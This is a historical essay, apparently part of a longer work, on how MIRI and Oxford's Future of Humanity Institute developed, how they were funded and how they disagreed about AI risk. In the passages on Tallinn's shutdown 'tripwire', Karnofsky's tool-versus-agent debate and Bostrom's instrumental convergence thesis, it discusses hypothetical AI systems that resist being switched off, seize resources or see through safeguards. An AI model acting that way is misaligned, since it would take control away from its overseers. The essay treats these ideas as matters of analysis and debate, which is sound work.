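In 2010 the Singularity Institute added the aim to "otherwise improve the probability of humanity surviving future technological advances". Taken literally, this would have covered a project on engineered viruses, but the word "otherwise" implies that safe AI was also a way to help humanity survive. On its website at the time, FHI promised only careful thinking about "big-picture questions" and named no particular danger.

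Most of the leaders evidently saw the other work as a means to Friendly AI. Yudkowsky had said in 2003 that he wanted to write about rationality to attract programmers. In the 2011 interview, the staff called one of their main activities "evangelism", which meant getting people interested so that the staff could assemble a Friendly AI team later. They thought a full project might cost several million dollars a year, and they had neither the money nor the people.

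The nutrition panel is harder to explain this way. The staff said it would show outsiders how competent they were, but also that it would help people directly and that Vassar wanted to organise good thinkers to solve important problems "beyond AI". At least one leader therefore seems to have valued such work for its own sake. The staff were also unsure whether the panel would be part of the institute.

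Around the end of 2011, a LessWrong user complained that years of blogging had apparently not brought the Singularity Institute a single full-time researcher on Friendly AI. Shulman replied that more and more talented mathematicians and computer scientists were taking an interest, and some had begun doctorates in AI. But he said there was hardly a team for them to join. Yudkowsky planned to return to AI research once the book was finished.

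"Exclusive" therefore describes the institute's main goal fairly well, but not how its staff spent their time. Almost any activity can count as a means to Friendly AI if it makes people think better or trust the institute more. In 2012 the staff moved the rationality training into a separate organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which made it easier for donors to see what they were funding.

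### Two institutes and one donation

Luke Muehlhauser, who joined the Singularity Institute in 2011 and became its executive director that November, thought the two organizations complemented each other. Commenting on Sotala's comparison, he wrote that Oxford's name brought credibility and funding to the study of existential risk, and that FHI's output was "rather incredible". The Singularity Institute could do things a university would not, such as publishing *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001, when hardly anyone in academic machine ethics was asking such questions, and recruiting people through a story about Harry Potter.

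Bostrom said much the same in an interview a few weeks later. He thought a university could more easily attract postdoctoral researchers and get policymakers to listen, while the Singularity Institute could more easily hire people with unusual backgrounds. He suggested that if either institute were about to close, it was probably the one to support.

This advice is sensible about which institutions should exist, but a donor choosing between two healthy ones still has to ask where the next £1,000 would do more good. One commenter suggested splitting donations between the two institutes to avoid the decision. Another asked why the usual objection to splitting didn't apply. According to that objection, a small gift barely changes what either organisation needs most, so all of it should go wherever it helps more.

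Shulman tried to estimate what more money would achieve at FHI, where a two-year appointment cost about $200,000 in all. Judged by their contribution to reducing existential risk, he called the past appointments "some hits and some misses", and he guessed that one in every two or three produced someone as useful as Sandberg or Ord. A donor would then have to spend

2 × $200,000 = $400,000 to 3 × $200,000 = $600,000

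to get one such researcher for two years, though the other appointments might still produce something of value.

The Singularity Institute was much cheaper per person. It paid Yudkowsky about $80,000 a year and Salamon $36,000, so $200,000 would have covered Salamon's salary for five and a half years. This comparison makes the institute look somewhat cheaper than it was, because it leaves out offices and other costs that Shulman's figure for FHI includes. It also doesn't measure what the extra years would produce. Shulman worked for the Singularity Institute and might have been expected to favour it, but he based his estimate for FHI on named people whose work any donor could read. The Singularity Institute had far fewer publications for donors to judge.

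In February 2011, the Singularity Institute's staff told Karnofsky that they had no immediate plans for additional funding, although their needs could change greatly if they found the right team.

### Tallinn's defence

The staff suggested that Karnofsky talk to Tallinn. The two spoke by phone on 10 May 2011 and continued by email into June. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, joined the call. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) published the exchange, which contains a better argument about the institute's value than most of the institute's own publicity.

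Tallinn did not claim to know its research well. He thought its most important contribution by far was pointing out the problem, since many AI developers he met had never considered it. He would also have liked the institute to build practical tools, such as a "tripwire", a hidden mechanism that shuts an AI down if it behaves abnormally. He fully accepted the danger but disagreed on this point with Yudkowsky, who had refused to rely on any safeguard that an AI might see through.

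Karnofsky objected that it was too early for such work and compared it to designing Facebook before anyone had built the internet. Tallinn answered that he thought there was at least a 10% chance of dying in an AI disaster, which made him like someone with a terminal illness who looks for a cure even if the time isn't ideal. He also compared the institute's work to defusing a bomb.

Amodei doubted that comparison. He suggested that there might be no bomb, or one that looked quite different from what they imagined, and that the actions they thought would defuse it might be the most likely to set it off. Karnofsky added that people who know nothing about bombs may be unable to help the bomb squad and should work on something else. Tallinn replied that intelligence had already transformed the planet once, so the burden of proof was on anyone who thought the institute's efforts were useless.

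Karnofsky imagined an AI that worked like Google Maps. The user would give it a goal, and the program would use a fixed set of data to predict the result of each possible action, score each one, display the best and stop. Google Maps doesn't drive the car, and Karnofsky saw no reason why a much more intelligent program would have to act on its own advice either.

Tallinn thought this safety was fragile. Anyone could write a short "master" program that repeatedly queried the AI for the best next step and carried it out. If the program's goal was to minimise the oxygen in the atmosphere, it could query the AI for the data to send over the internet to achieve that, send them, and repeat. Competing companies or governments would also want to reduce the time their AI spent waiting for a person to respond.

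Karnofsky accepted that such a machine would be extremely dangerous, but mainly because a greedy owner could ask it for weapons and take over the world. He thought that owner would not bother with a theory of Friendliness, and a well-meaning owner might not need one. Tallinn answered that the institute's work made it more likely that careful developers would build the machine first.

Developers have since turned question-answering programs into agents roughly as Tallinn described, by running them in a loop and letting them act. But this happened gradually, and researchers could test many weaker systems along the way, which is closer to what Karnofsky expected. It also gave later safety researchers evidence that nobody had in 2011.

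### Karnofsky's case against the institute

In mid-2010 Karnofsky wrote on GiveWell's blog that AI carried enormous risks and benefits that deserved serious discussion, but that the Singularity Institute was not a strong opportunity for donors. He planned to attend that year's Summit to learn more.

In May 2012 Karnofsky set out his reasons at length on LessWrong, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012). He called reducing global catastrophic risks a promising cause for philanthropy, particularly where extinction was possible. But he denied that someone who cares about a cause should support an organisation simply because it is the only one working on it. If success in one cause would do 100 times as much good as success in another, but the organisation working on it is 1,000 times less likely to succeed, a donation to it does only a tenth as much good.

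He had three objections to the institute's argument. He thought that even a superintelligence designed to be Friendly, with a safety proof checked by 100 of the world's most able people, would have more than a 90% chance of ending in disaster. Complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test them first, he argued, and this one allowed no second attempt. He also complained that the institute had ignored the difference between agents and tools, such as his imagined version of Google Maps, and that its work might increase the danger if it encouraged people to build agents. Finally, he thought it more than 90% likely that the distinction between "Friendly" and "Unfriendly" goals would turn out to be irrelevant or unimportant, because AI would probably develop in ways nobody had foreseen.

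His criticisms of the organisation were just as damaging. Its goal was Friendly AI, but it seemed to spend most of its time on LessWrong, rationality training and popular books. Its staff and supporters appeared to believe they were unusually rational, but they had few achievements that would convince an outsider. The 2009 theft was equal to more than a fifth of that year's $541,080 budget. He advised donors who cared about existential risk to wait for a better option and put their money in a donor-advised fund, an account held by a charity from which they could recommend grants later.

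He also rejected the argument that even a tiny chance of success would justify a donation. Using Bostrom's figures, a one-in-10²⁰ chance of saving 10³⁸ future lives is worth 10¹⁸ lives on average, far more than any ordinary charity could save. But a swindler could promise the same thing, and a donor who accepted this reasoning would have to pay. Philosophers call this problem *Pascal's Mugging*. Karnofsky (2016) recalled that most of the supporters he met had relied on the tiny-chance argument, but the institute's staff told him in 2011 that they rejected it too. Yudkowsky thought the probability of a large effect was not tiny.

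### The institute's replies

Muehlhauser read a draft of Karnofsky's criticism before it was published and agreed with much of it, especially about past management. He answered the rest in *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute* (2012). He justified putting AI ahead of other existential risks mainly with Yudkowsky's 2008 argument that a safe superintelligence could deal with the others.

Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky argued that a powerful tool AI would have hidden dangers, so its builders would need much the same expertise as the builders of a Friendly agent. Muehlhauser added that even if six careful teams built only tools, a seventh could still build an agent. That possibility is a good reason to study agents, but it doesn't address Karnofsky's worry that a team with a theory it can't test may be too confident to stop.

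Muehlhauser also dropped one of the stronger premises in Yudkowsky's case, writing that the institute's work did not depend on a sudden intelligence explosion. He argued that machines would eventually do most tasks but would not necessarily do what people wanted, and that people should start on research because it could improve the odds of a good outcome. This argument is much easier to accept, but it gives less support for treating AI as the one problem that determines how all the others turn out, because a slower transition would leave more time for governments and other researchers to help.

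He said the years of outreach had to come first. A Friendly AI team would need at least a few million dollars a year and some brilliant mathematicians who cared about the problem, and the institute could find neither without building a movement. Karnofsky had anticipated this defence. He argued that if spreading rationality was really the institute's main activity, it had to show that its own views came from superior rationality, which it had not tried to do.

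In the comments he argued more generally that the broader the institute's mission, the more impressive its team ought to be. A group working on one narrow mathematical question can show fairly easily that nobody else is doing the same work, while one that offers to improve humanity's chances in general is competing with every other organisation that might do so, including FHI. The wider mission of 2010 therefore made the institute harder to recommend.

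Yudkowsky told readers who doubted his ability to identify good mathematical problems that they should probably fund CFAR instead. He also objected when a commenter called the institute's claims extraordinary and asked for extraordinary evidence. He wrote that a claim can have enormous consequences without being improbable, and gave the example of carbon dioxide warming the planet, which ordinary physics predicts. He was right about that, but the commenter had asked for evidence that the institute was exceptionally good at turning money into safety, and the size of the danger was not evidence of that.

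Karnofsky's advice to wait also had a weakness. One reader asked him to describe an organisation that would meet his standard, and to estimate how likely it was to appear within five or ten years if donors put their money aside. Muehlhauser thought reforming the existing institute would be easier than starting another, because the institute already had supporters and had learned from its mistakes. He also pointed out that the charity holding a donor-advised fund isn't obliged to spend the money as the donor wishes.

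Since September 2011 the institute had introduced a strategic plan, a donor database and monthly progress reports, and several people now checked its bank accounts. Muehlhauser admitted that many of these improvements came straight from a beginner's handbook for non-profits, and that when he first called the institute's advisers, most said nobody there had ever asked for their advice.

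## 2009 to 2026: Oxford turns to AI and the Singularity Institute narrows further

In 2009 Bostrom began a book about existential risk in general. Sandberg recalls the chapter on AI "getting out of hand" because the dangers of self-improving machines turned out to be a much deeper subject than FHI expected. The chapter grew into a research project and then into a separate book, *Superintelligence*, which Oxford University Press published in 2014. Meanwhile, the Singularity Institute sold its conference, changed its name and gave up nearly everything except research.

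### Oxford makes AI its main subject

By 2010 FHI was finishing its work on human enhancement. According to Sandberg, its members had decided that enhancement would matter much less in the coming years than catastrophic risks and AI, and the academic debate had settled into fixed positions. The EU grant for ENHANCE had also ended in 2008, so FHI would have needed a new funder to continue on the same scale.

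FHI held its first conference on AI in January 2011. The speakers included Demis Hassabis, who had just co-founded the AI company DeepMind. Participants could read an early manuscript of Bostrom's book. FHI hired Stuart Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012 to work on technical AI safety. A study group discussed Bostrom's drafts and wrote its own papers.

The case for worrying about superintelligence rests largely on two ideas that Bostrom set out in a 2012 paper. The *orthogonality thesis* is that a machine can have almost any goal, however intelligent it is. The *instrumental convergence thesis* is that machines with very different goals would have reasons to do many of the same things. A machine trying to cure malaria and one trying to count the pebbles on a beach would both do better with more computers, and both would fail if they were switched off. A superintelligence might therefore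 take people's resources and resist their control without being hostile to them. Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter had relied on much the same ideas, and Sandberg describes FHI as formalising what the small AI safety community was already discussing.

*Superintelligence* became a bestseller. Ough records that Elon Musk and Bill Gates praised it, and that Sam Altman, who later led OpenAI, called it "the best thing I've seen" on the risk from AI. Musk also gave FHI money. In October 2015 Bostrom briefed a United Nations committee on the dangers of future technologies.

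FHI's researchers came to think that a technical solution might not be enough, because companies and governments would still have to adopt it. The political scientist Allan Dafoe therefore started an AI governance programme in 2017, and it grew into FHI's largest team.

### The Singularity Institute keeps only its research

On 6 December 2012 Singularity University (2012), an educational organisation in California, announced that it had bought the Singularity Summit. As part of the deal, the Singularity Institute agreed to change its name to avoid confusion between the two organisations. MIRI (2013) explained that it had chosen a very general name partly because researchers said they could feel awkward working somewhere whose name sounded narrow or "partisan".

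The rationality training had already moved to CFAR. MIRI's *January 2013 Newsletter* (2013) reported that CFAR was now a separate charity that relied entirely on its own funding. The newsletter also reported that the institute had produced more peer-reviewed publications in 2012 than in all previous years combined.

In April 2013 MIRI announced that it had narrowed its work from three activities to research alone (MIRI 2013). It would do much less public outreach, partly because FHI and the new Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge could do this with the prestige of their universities. This nearly reversed the earlier roles, since FHI would now explain the danger from AI to the public while MIRI wrote technical papers.

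MIRI also narrowed its research. It had been writing explanations of its ideas, studying strategy (such as which present actions would help most) and working on the theory of Friendly AI. In 2013 it put the mathematical part of that theory first. Good strategic research was hard to buy, because very few people knew enough to do it and academics often rejected the assumptions behind it. Mathematicians could quickly understand a clearly stated problem and enjoy working on it without caring about superintelligence. MIRI still presented Friendly AI as a way to reduce "all other catastrophic risks".

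One of the first problems was the *Löbian obstacle*. Suppose an AI acts only when it can prove from a fixed set of axioms that an action is safe, and it is considering building a more capable successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms. Before it can approve the successor, it has to prove that whatever the successor proves safe really is safe. But Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, implies that axioms which prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" also prove the statement itself. If the AI's axioms proved this conditional for every statement, they would prove every statement, including false ones. The AI can avoid this by giving its successor weaker axioms, but each later successor would need still weaker ones, even though the purpose was to improve with each generation.

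The four people at MIRI's first research workshop, in November 2012, worked on a related difficulty, Tarski's theorem that a sufficiently powerful formal language can't define truth for its own sentences. They found a partial way around it by having the system assign probabilities to its sentences, including sentences about those probabilities. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, commented on a draft within hours of MIRI posting it on its blog.

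Gowers's interest was good evidence that mathematicians would engage with the work, but not that the work would make AI safer. A theorem about a machine that proves its actions safe is useful only if powerful machines resemble it, and the leading systems are now neural networks, which don't prove their actions safe before they act. The move did answer part of Karnofsky's 2012 criticism, because outsiders could at least check whether a proof was right.

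Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky had somewhat different reasons for the change. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Muehlhauser said he was less confident than Yudkowsky about how AI would develop. He supported technical research largely because nobody else would start it, and because he expected some insights about strategy to come only from doing it. In his letter to supporters, *Greetings from The Executive Director*, he described the change as something the institute had wanted for about ten years.

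### Joint workshops and remaining disagreements

Researchers from the two institutes now worked together regularly. MIRI (2013) listed Armstrong and Dewey among the participants in its second workshop that April. In November both of them joined Yudkowsky at MIRI's first workshop in Oxford. MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2014) lists several papers with authors from both institutes, including *Why We Need Friendly AI* by Muehlhauser and Bostrom. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled teams competing to build the first powerful AI, and showed how a winner-takes-all prize can lead them to sacrifice safety for speed.

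In May 2016 ten members of MIRI flew to Oxford for a week-long workshop on controlling AI. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Annual Review 2016* (2016) also describes a 22-day series of meetings that the two institutes hosted in Berkeley, with more than fifty participants from 25 institutions. Jan Leike, who had come to the 2013 Oxford workshop from the University of Freiburg, joined FHI in 2016 and soon moved to DeepMind. Ough credits him and Paul Christiano, another researcher who spent time at FHI, with helping create reinforcement learning from human feedback. This method, which trains a model to give the kind of answers that people have rated highly, became a standard part of building language models.

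By then both institutes believed that a superintelligence would be dangerous unless its makers solved a difficult problem first, but they disagreed about how to solve it. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Nick Bostrom, May 4, 2015* (2015), Bostrom named MIRI's research agenda as one promising approach, alongside Christiano's ideas and some topics in ordinary computer science. He thought the best approach might be one nobody had thought of yet, so the field should try many and donors should choose capable people over particular projects. MIRI had chosen one kind of problem because it thought it could do that work better than anyone else, though Bostrom's advice leaves room for an institute like that.

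Bostrom also worried relatively little about attracting talent to AI. He argued that if 100 able people joined AI safety and another 100 joined AI development, the result would be much safer, because the safety field was so small. If 50 people worked on safety and 10,000 on development, for example, the number working on safety would triple while the number working on development would grow by 1%.

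He still worried about the other risks on his list. In the same conversation, he said that faster progress in nanotechnology would probably increase existential risk, and that bacterial engineering and gene synthesis were likely to increase it too.

Drexler, a senior researcher at FHI who had joined in 2011, disagreed with a premise that Bostrom and Yudkowsky shared. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argued that many tasks don't require a single machine with goals of its own, and that companies would probably prefer a large collection of specialised AI services. Karnofsky had earlier made a similar point against the Singularity Institute, using an imagined version of Google Maps as his example.

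### What stayed broad

FHI's longest project outside AI in these years was its work with Amlin, which wanted to know whether insurers' reliance on the same few models could cause a crisis like the financial crisis of 2007–08. Suppose ten insurers each use a different model, and each model has a 5% chance of badly underestimating the damage from a great storm. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in 10 trillion, but if the insurers all use the same model, it is 5%.

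The researchers studied biases and shared errors in the insurance industry, and in 2015 they produced a system for scoring the risk insurers created by relying on the same models. Sandberg calls the work useful but "not a natural fit" for FHI, which later passed it to another group at Oxford.

FHI's breadth was still partly due to its funders. In April 2014 its annual budget was about £700,000, and more than 80% came from industry and academic funders through two large projects. *A conversation with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on 24 April 2014* (Beckstead, 2014), an interview with FHI's academic manager, reports that Bostrom and Dewey could work almost entirely on what they thought most important, but the other researchers were under "fairly substantial constraints" in choosing their subjects.

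Yet Ó hÉigeartaigh said FHI might also spend extra money on subjects other than AI. With another £600,000, it might hire people who knew about synthetic biology or the history of technology. With £3 million, it might study particular risks in great depth, and he named synthetic biology, nuclear war and surveillance.

FHI acted on part of this in 2016, when it hired Piers Millett as its first specialist in biotechnology policy. He had been acting head of the office that supports the UN treaty against biological weapons. That year other FHI researchers proposed using liability insurance to control gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a germ more dangerous to study it. Laboratories would then pay for some of the risk they imposed on others. FHI went on to build a biosecurity team, whose members and their colleagues worked on tracing engineered germs to the laboratories that made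 them and collected records of dangerous germs escaping from laboratories. When Covid arrived, FHI researchers set up a forecasting project that reached 10,000 users a day.

Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) was FHI's broadest study of existential risk since *Global Catastrophic Risks*. Ord gave his own estimate of the risk from each danger over the next hundred years. He discussed the main estimates in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, an interview with Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020). AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance of existential catastrophe within 100 years* (2020) gives his figures for nuclear war and climate change. The table compares his estimates with the medians from FHI's 2008 survey.

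| Danger | 2008 survey: extinction before 2100 | Ord: existential catastrophe within 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 5% | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 2% | 1 in 30 |
| Nuclear war | 1% | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | Not in the table of medians above | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 0.05% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Any cause | 19% | 1 in 6 |

The two columns don't measure quite the same thing, because Ord also counts disasters that leave survivors without a future worth having. The totals are still similar, but AI makes up about a quarter of the 2008 total and 60% of the total in Ord's book. On his figures, reducing the AI risk from 10% to 9.9% would do as much good as eliminating the risk from nuclear war.

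An institute that accepted these numbers would put most of its effort into AI, unless it could do far more to reduce another risk. It would still have a good reason to employ biologists, since Ord considers engineered pandemics a third as dangerous as AI.

Ord warned readers not to treat the figures as precise and said they are meant to show "the right order of magnitude" (quoted in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*). A longer forum essay, *Critical Review of The Precipice*, argues that Ord greatly overestimated the risks from AI and engineered pandemics, the two risks that make the present century look so unusual. If the critic is right about both, Ord's one-in-six total would fall by more than half.

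### Argument, progress or money

The order of events suggests that argument came first. Bostrom began his book in 2009, and FHI held its first AI conference and hired Armstrong in 2011. Bostrom had been warning about superintelligence since the 1990s, and he then found that he couldn't treat it at the same length as other risks.

Progress in AI probably mattered more to what happened next. Ough connects the change to the early 2010s, when machine learning was advancing and the "AI winter", a long slump in AI research, was ending. This helps explain why others took up AI and why FHI kept expanding its work on it, but Bostrom had started before most of that progress.

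In 2011 the Oxford Martin School agreed to a second round of funding, worth £1.2 million between 2012 and 2014, for research on technological change and its social effects. The funding allowed Bostrom to write about AI but did not require him to. The economist Carl Frey and the machine-learning researcher Michael Osborne produced their well-known estimate that 47% of jobs might be at risk from automation under the same programme. Alexander Tamas, a private donor, paid for Dewey's position.

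After *Superintelligence* was published, FHI's researchers won $1.8 million in the first round of grants from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from technology. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that grew out of GiveWell, gave FHI £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. FHI had begun turning to AI years earlier, so these grants can't have caused the shift, but they made it much larger.

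They also help to test whether restricted funding caused FHI's breadth. According to Sandberg, the new money let FHI expand wherever its members thought they could do most good. AI governance became the largest programme, so FHI did move further towards AI when it was free to choose. But its members also started or expanded work on biosecurity, how to value future populations, the moral status of digital minds and what a civilisation could achieve in space. The early grants can explain why FHI did so much work on enhancement, but not why its members continued to study so many other subjects.

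Open Philanthropy's own interests may have had some influence. It filed the 2017 grant under the risks of advanced AI, although the money was for general support.

### The end of the Future of Humanity Institute

FHI closed on 16 April 2024. In its closing statement, the Future of Humanity Institute (2024) blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. In 2020 the faculty stopped FHI from raising money or hiring, and in late 2023 it decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. The news site Daily Nous, in *The End of the Future of Humanity Institute*, also attributed the closure to the faculty's decisions.

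Sandberg describes FHI's last years as "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". An FHI administrator invented a unit of work called the Oxford, equal to reading and writing 308 emails. Getting one small grant into FHI's account took that many, even after the donor and the university had both approved it. The hiring freeze left much of the £13.3 million unspent, and many of the younger researchers moved on. Dafoe's governance programme left the university in 2021 to escape the same restrictions and became an independent organisation.

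This is FHI's side of the story, but Sandberg also admits that the institute made mistakes. It put too little effort into its relations with the faculty, several times misjudged how other parts of the university would take what it said, and kept an informal structure for too long as it grew. Ough also mentions "historic and ongoing" mistakes by the staff that eventually had consequences for them, and says that people later used Musk's support against the institute.

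Neither explanation involves a disagreement over AI or other risks. FHI had more money than ever for its preferred research, but lost the ability to spend it because it was part of a university, which had looked like one of its main strengths in 2011. MIRI, which had no university faculty above it, survived even though by its own account its research had gone badly.

### MIRI calls for a halt

In 2017 MIRI began a research programme that involved much more engineering than its earlier work, because its leaders had come to think powerful AI might arrive fairly soon. In December 2020 its executive director, Nate Soares, wrote that this effort had "largely failed". A year later Yudkowsky called the world's situation "incredibly grim" and wrote that he saw no way out through hard work alone.

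MIRI (2024) announced that influencing policy and public opinion would probably come before research from then on. The success of ChatGPT had made advanced AI seem closer, but it had also made politicians and the public much more willing to listen. Yudkowsky's *TIME* article calling for an indefinite worldwide ban on large new training runs had been the magazine's most-read for a week. MIRI wanted governments to agree to stop progress towards smarter-than-human AI, or at least to build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical means to stop it later.

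MIRI's plan now needed everyone to cooperate, the kind of plan Yudkowsky had dismissed in 2008. MIRI acknowledged how difficult such an agreement would be, and said that until recently it had put more hope in a technical solution. It changed its mind because the technical work was going worse than it had hoped and public discussion was going better.

A halt would need to last long enough for something else to succeed. According to MIRI, Yudkowsky and Soares thought that people at their present level of intelligence should not try to solve the problem. They preferred to enhance human intelligence first, for example through uploading, and let the smarter people solve it. Yudkowsky had rejected enhancement in 1999 because it would take too long, and FHI had dropped it around 2010 because AI seemed more important. It became attractive again once MIRI's leaders had lost hope of making AI safe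 in time. In late 2023, MIRI's researchers gave a median forecast of nine years until human-level AI, so the plan depended on stopping AI development first.

Lisa Thiergart, who worked at MIRI, disagreed. She thought that research was still MIRI's main advantage, and that technical work on safety standards would do more to persuade officials and AI companies than philosophical arguments aimed at the public. A commenter on the announcement pointed out that perhaps only 10 or 20 people had ever tried original approaches to the problem, many of them with similar backgrounds, so their failure was weak evidence that nobody could succeed. This seems right, though a plan for avoiding extinction can't assume a breakthrough.

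MIRI's position has hardened since. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the institute drafted an international agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence. MIRI now states on its website that "our efforts failed to prevent the current emergency" and that the only reasonable response is to stop AI development altogether until someone has solved alignment, its current term for giving an AI safe goals. The institute does not oppose superintelligence permanently, and wrote in 2024 that it would be an enormous tragedy if humanity never built one.

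Bostrom left Oxford when FHI closed. His 2024 book *Deep Utopia* is about how people might find meaning if technology solved their practical problems. His 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence usually favours just a short delay if only existing people count. The paper was not his final verdict, but in it he considered how long a delay would be too long, while Yudkowsky's institute wanted to wait as long as safety required.

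In 1999 Yudkowsky wanted to build superintelligence almost regardless of the danger, while Bostrom warned that it could kill everyone. By 2026 Yudkowsky was much more opposed than Bostrom to building it soon.

### The argument of 2008 after eighteen years

The 2008 case for putting AI first assumed that one project could gain a decisive lead, which none has done so far. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from early 2024, Ord described a race between OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic that had become a race between the world's largest companies in 2023. Language models need so much computing power that a non-profit can no longer run a leading AI laboratory by itself, so the small, well-funded team Yudkowsky had hoped for could not have competed.

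This supports Hanson's side of the 2008 debate, but it isn't very reassuring. Competitors have a reason to neglect safety, as the joint paper on racing had warned, and a laboratory's own precautions can't protect anyone from a careless competitor. One of them could also still pull far ahead when AI systems do most of the research.

Yudkowsky had expected AI to pass through the human range very quickly, because he thought nothing about that range was special to a machine. Ord pointed out that it is special to a language model, which learns from text people have written. He thought such models might rise quickly to roughly the human level and then stop or slow down. AI has since passed that level in some fields, including mathematics, but this took years and a long series of models that anyone could try, rather than the week or so in Yudkowsky's fast scenario.

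The belief that good values don't appear by default is harder to judge. Language models, unlike the game-playing AIs of the 2010s, are trained on a great deal of writing about what people value. Ord concluded that the problem had shifted from teaching an AI about ethics to making it care about ethics. Bostrom had made the same distinction on the Extropians list in 1998, when he argued that a mind can understand a moral code without following it.

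Another premise was that superintelligence would come before some other disaster. Covid showed how much can go wrong in the meantime, though it never threatened to end civilisation. Ord suggested that it killed more than 25 million people, well above the 10 million deaths that Bostrom and Ćirković had said would clearly count as a global catastrophe in 2008. He also thought that the existential risk from climate change had fallen since he wrote his book, because the worst forecasts of emissions and warming now looked less likely, but that the risk from nuclear war had risen after Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

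Nobody yet has a Friendly superintelligence that could control the other dangers, and AI has made one of them, engineered disease, harder to control. In 2002 Bostrom listed badly programmed superintelligence and engineered disease as separate risks. Ord warned that language models could make it easier for someone to learn how to create and release a deadly new germ, unless developers removed this ability.

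Very few people want to cause a pandemic, so the risk depends heavily on how many people could. Suppose one person in a million would do it if they knew how. If 10,000 people have the necessary skill, the expected number of would-be attackers among them is 0.01. If AI gives the same skill to a million people, the expected number rises to 1. An AI could increase the risk in this way while following its user's instructions perfectly, even if it weren't superintelligent and had no goals of its own.

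AI companies now try to prevent their models from helping people make biological and similar weapons. Anthropic, for example, introduced stronger safeguards against this when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. MIRI's governance agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, argues against leaving AI development lightly regulated, partly because biological weapons seem much easier to make than to defend against.

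FHI's pandemic and AI researchers would therefore have had good reason to work on this problem together. An institute that worked only on the goals of a future superintelligence could easily have missed it, as could one that studied each danger separately.
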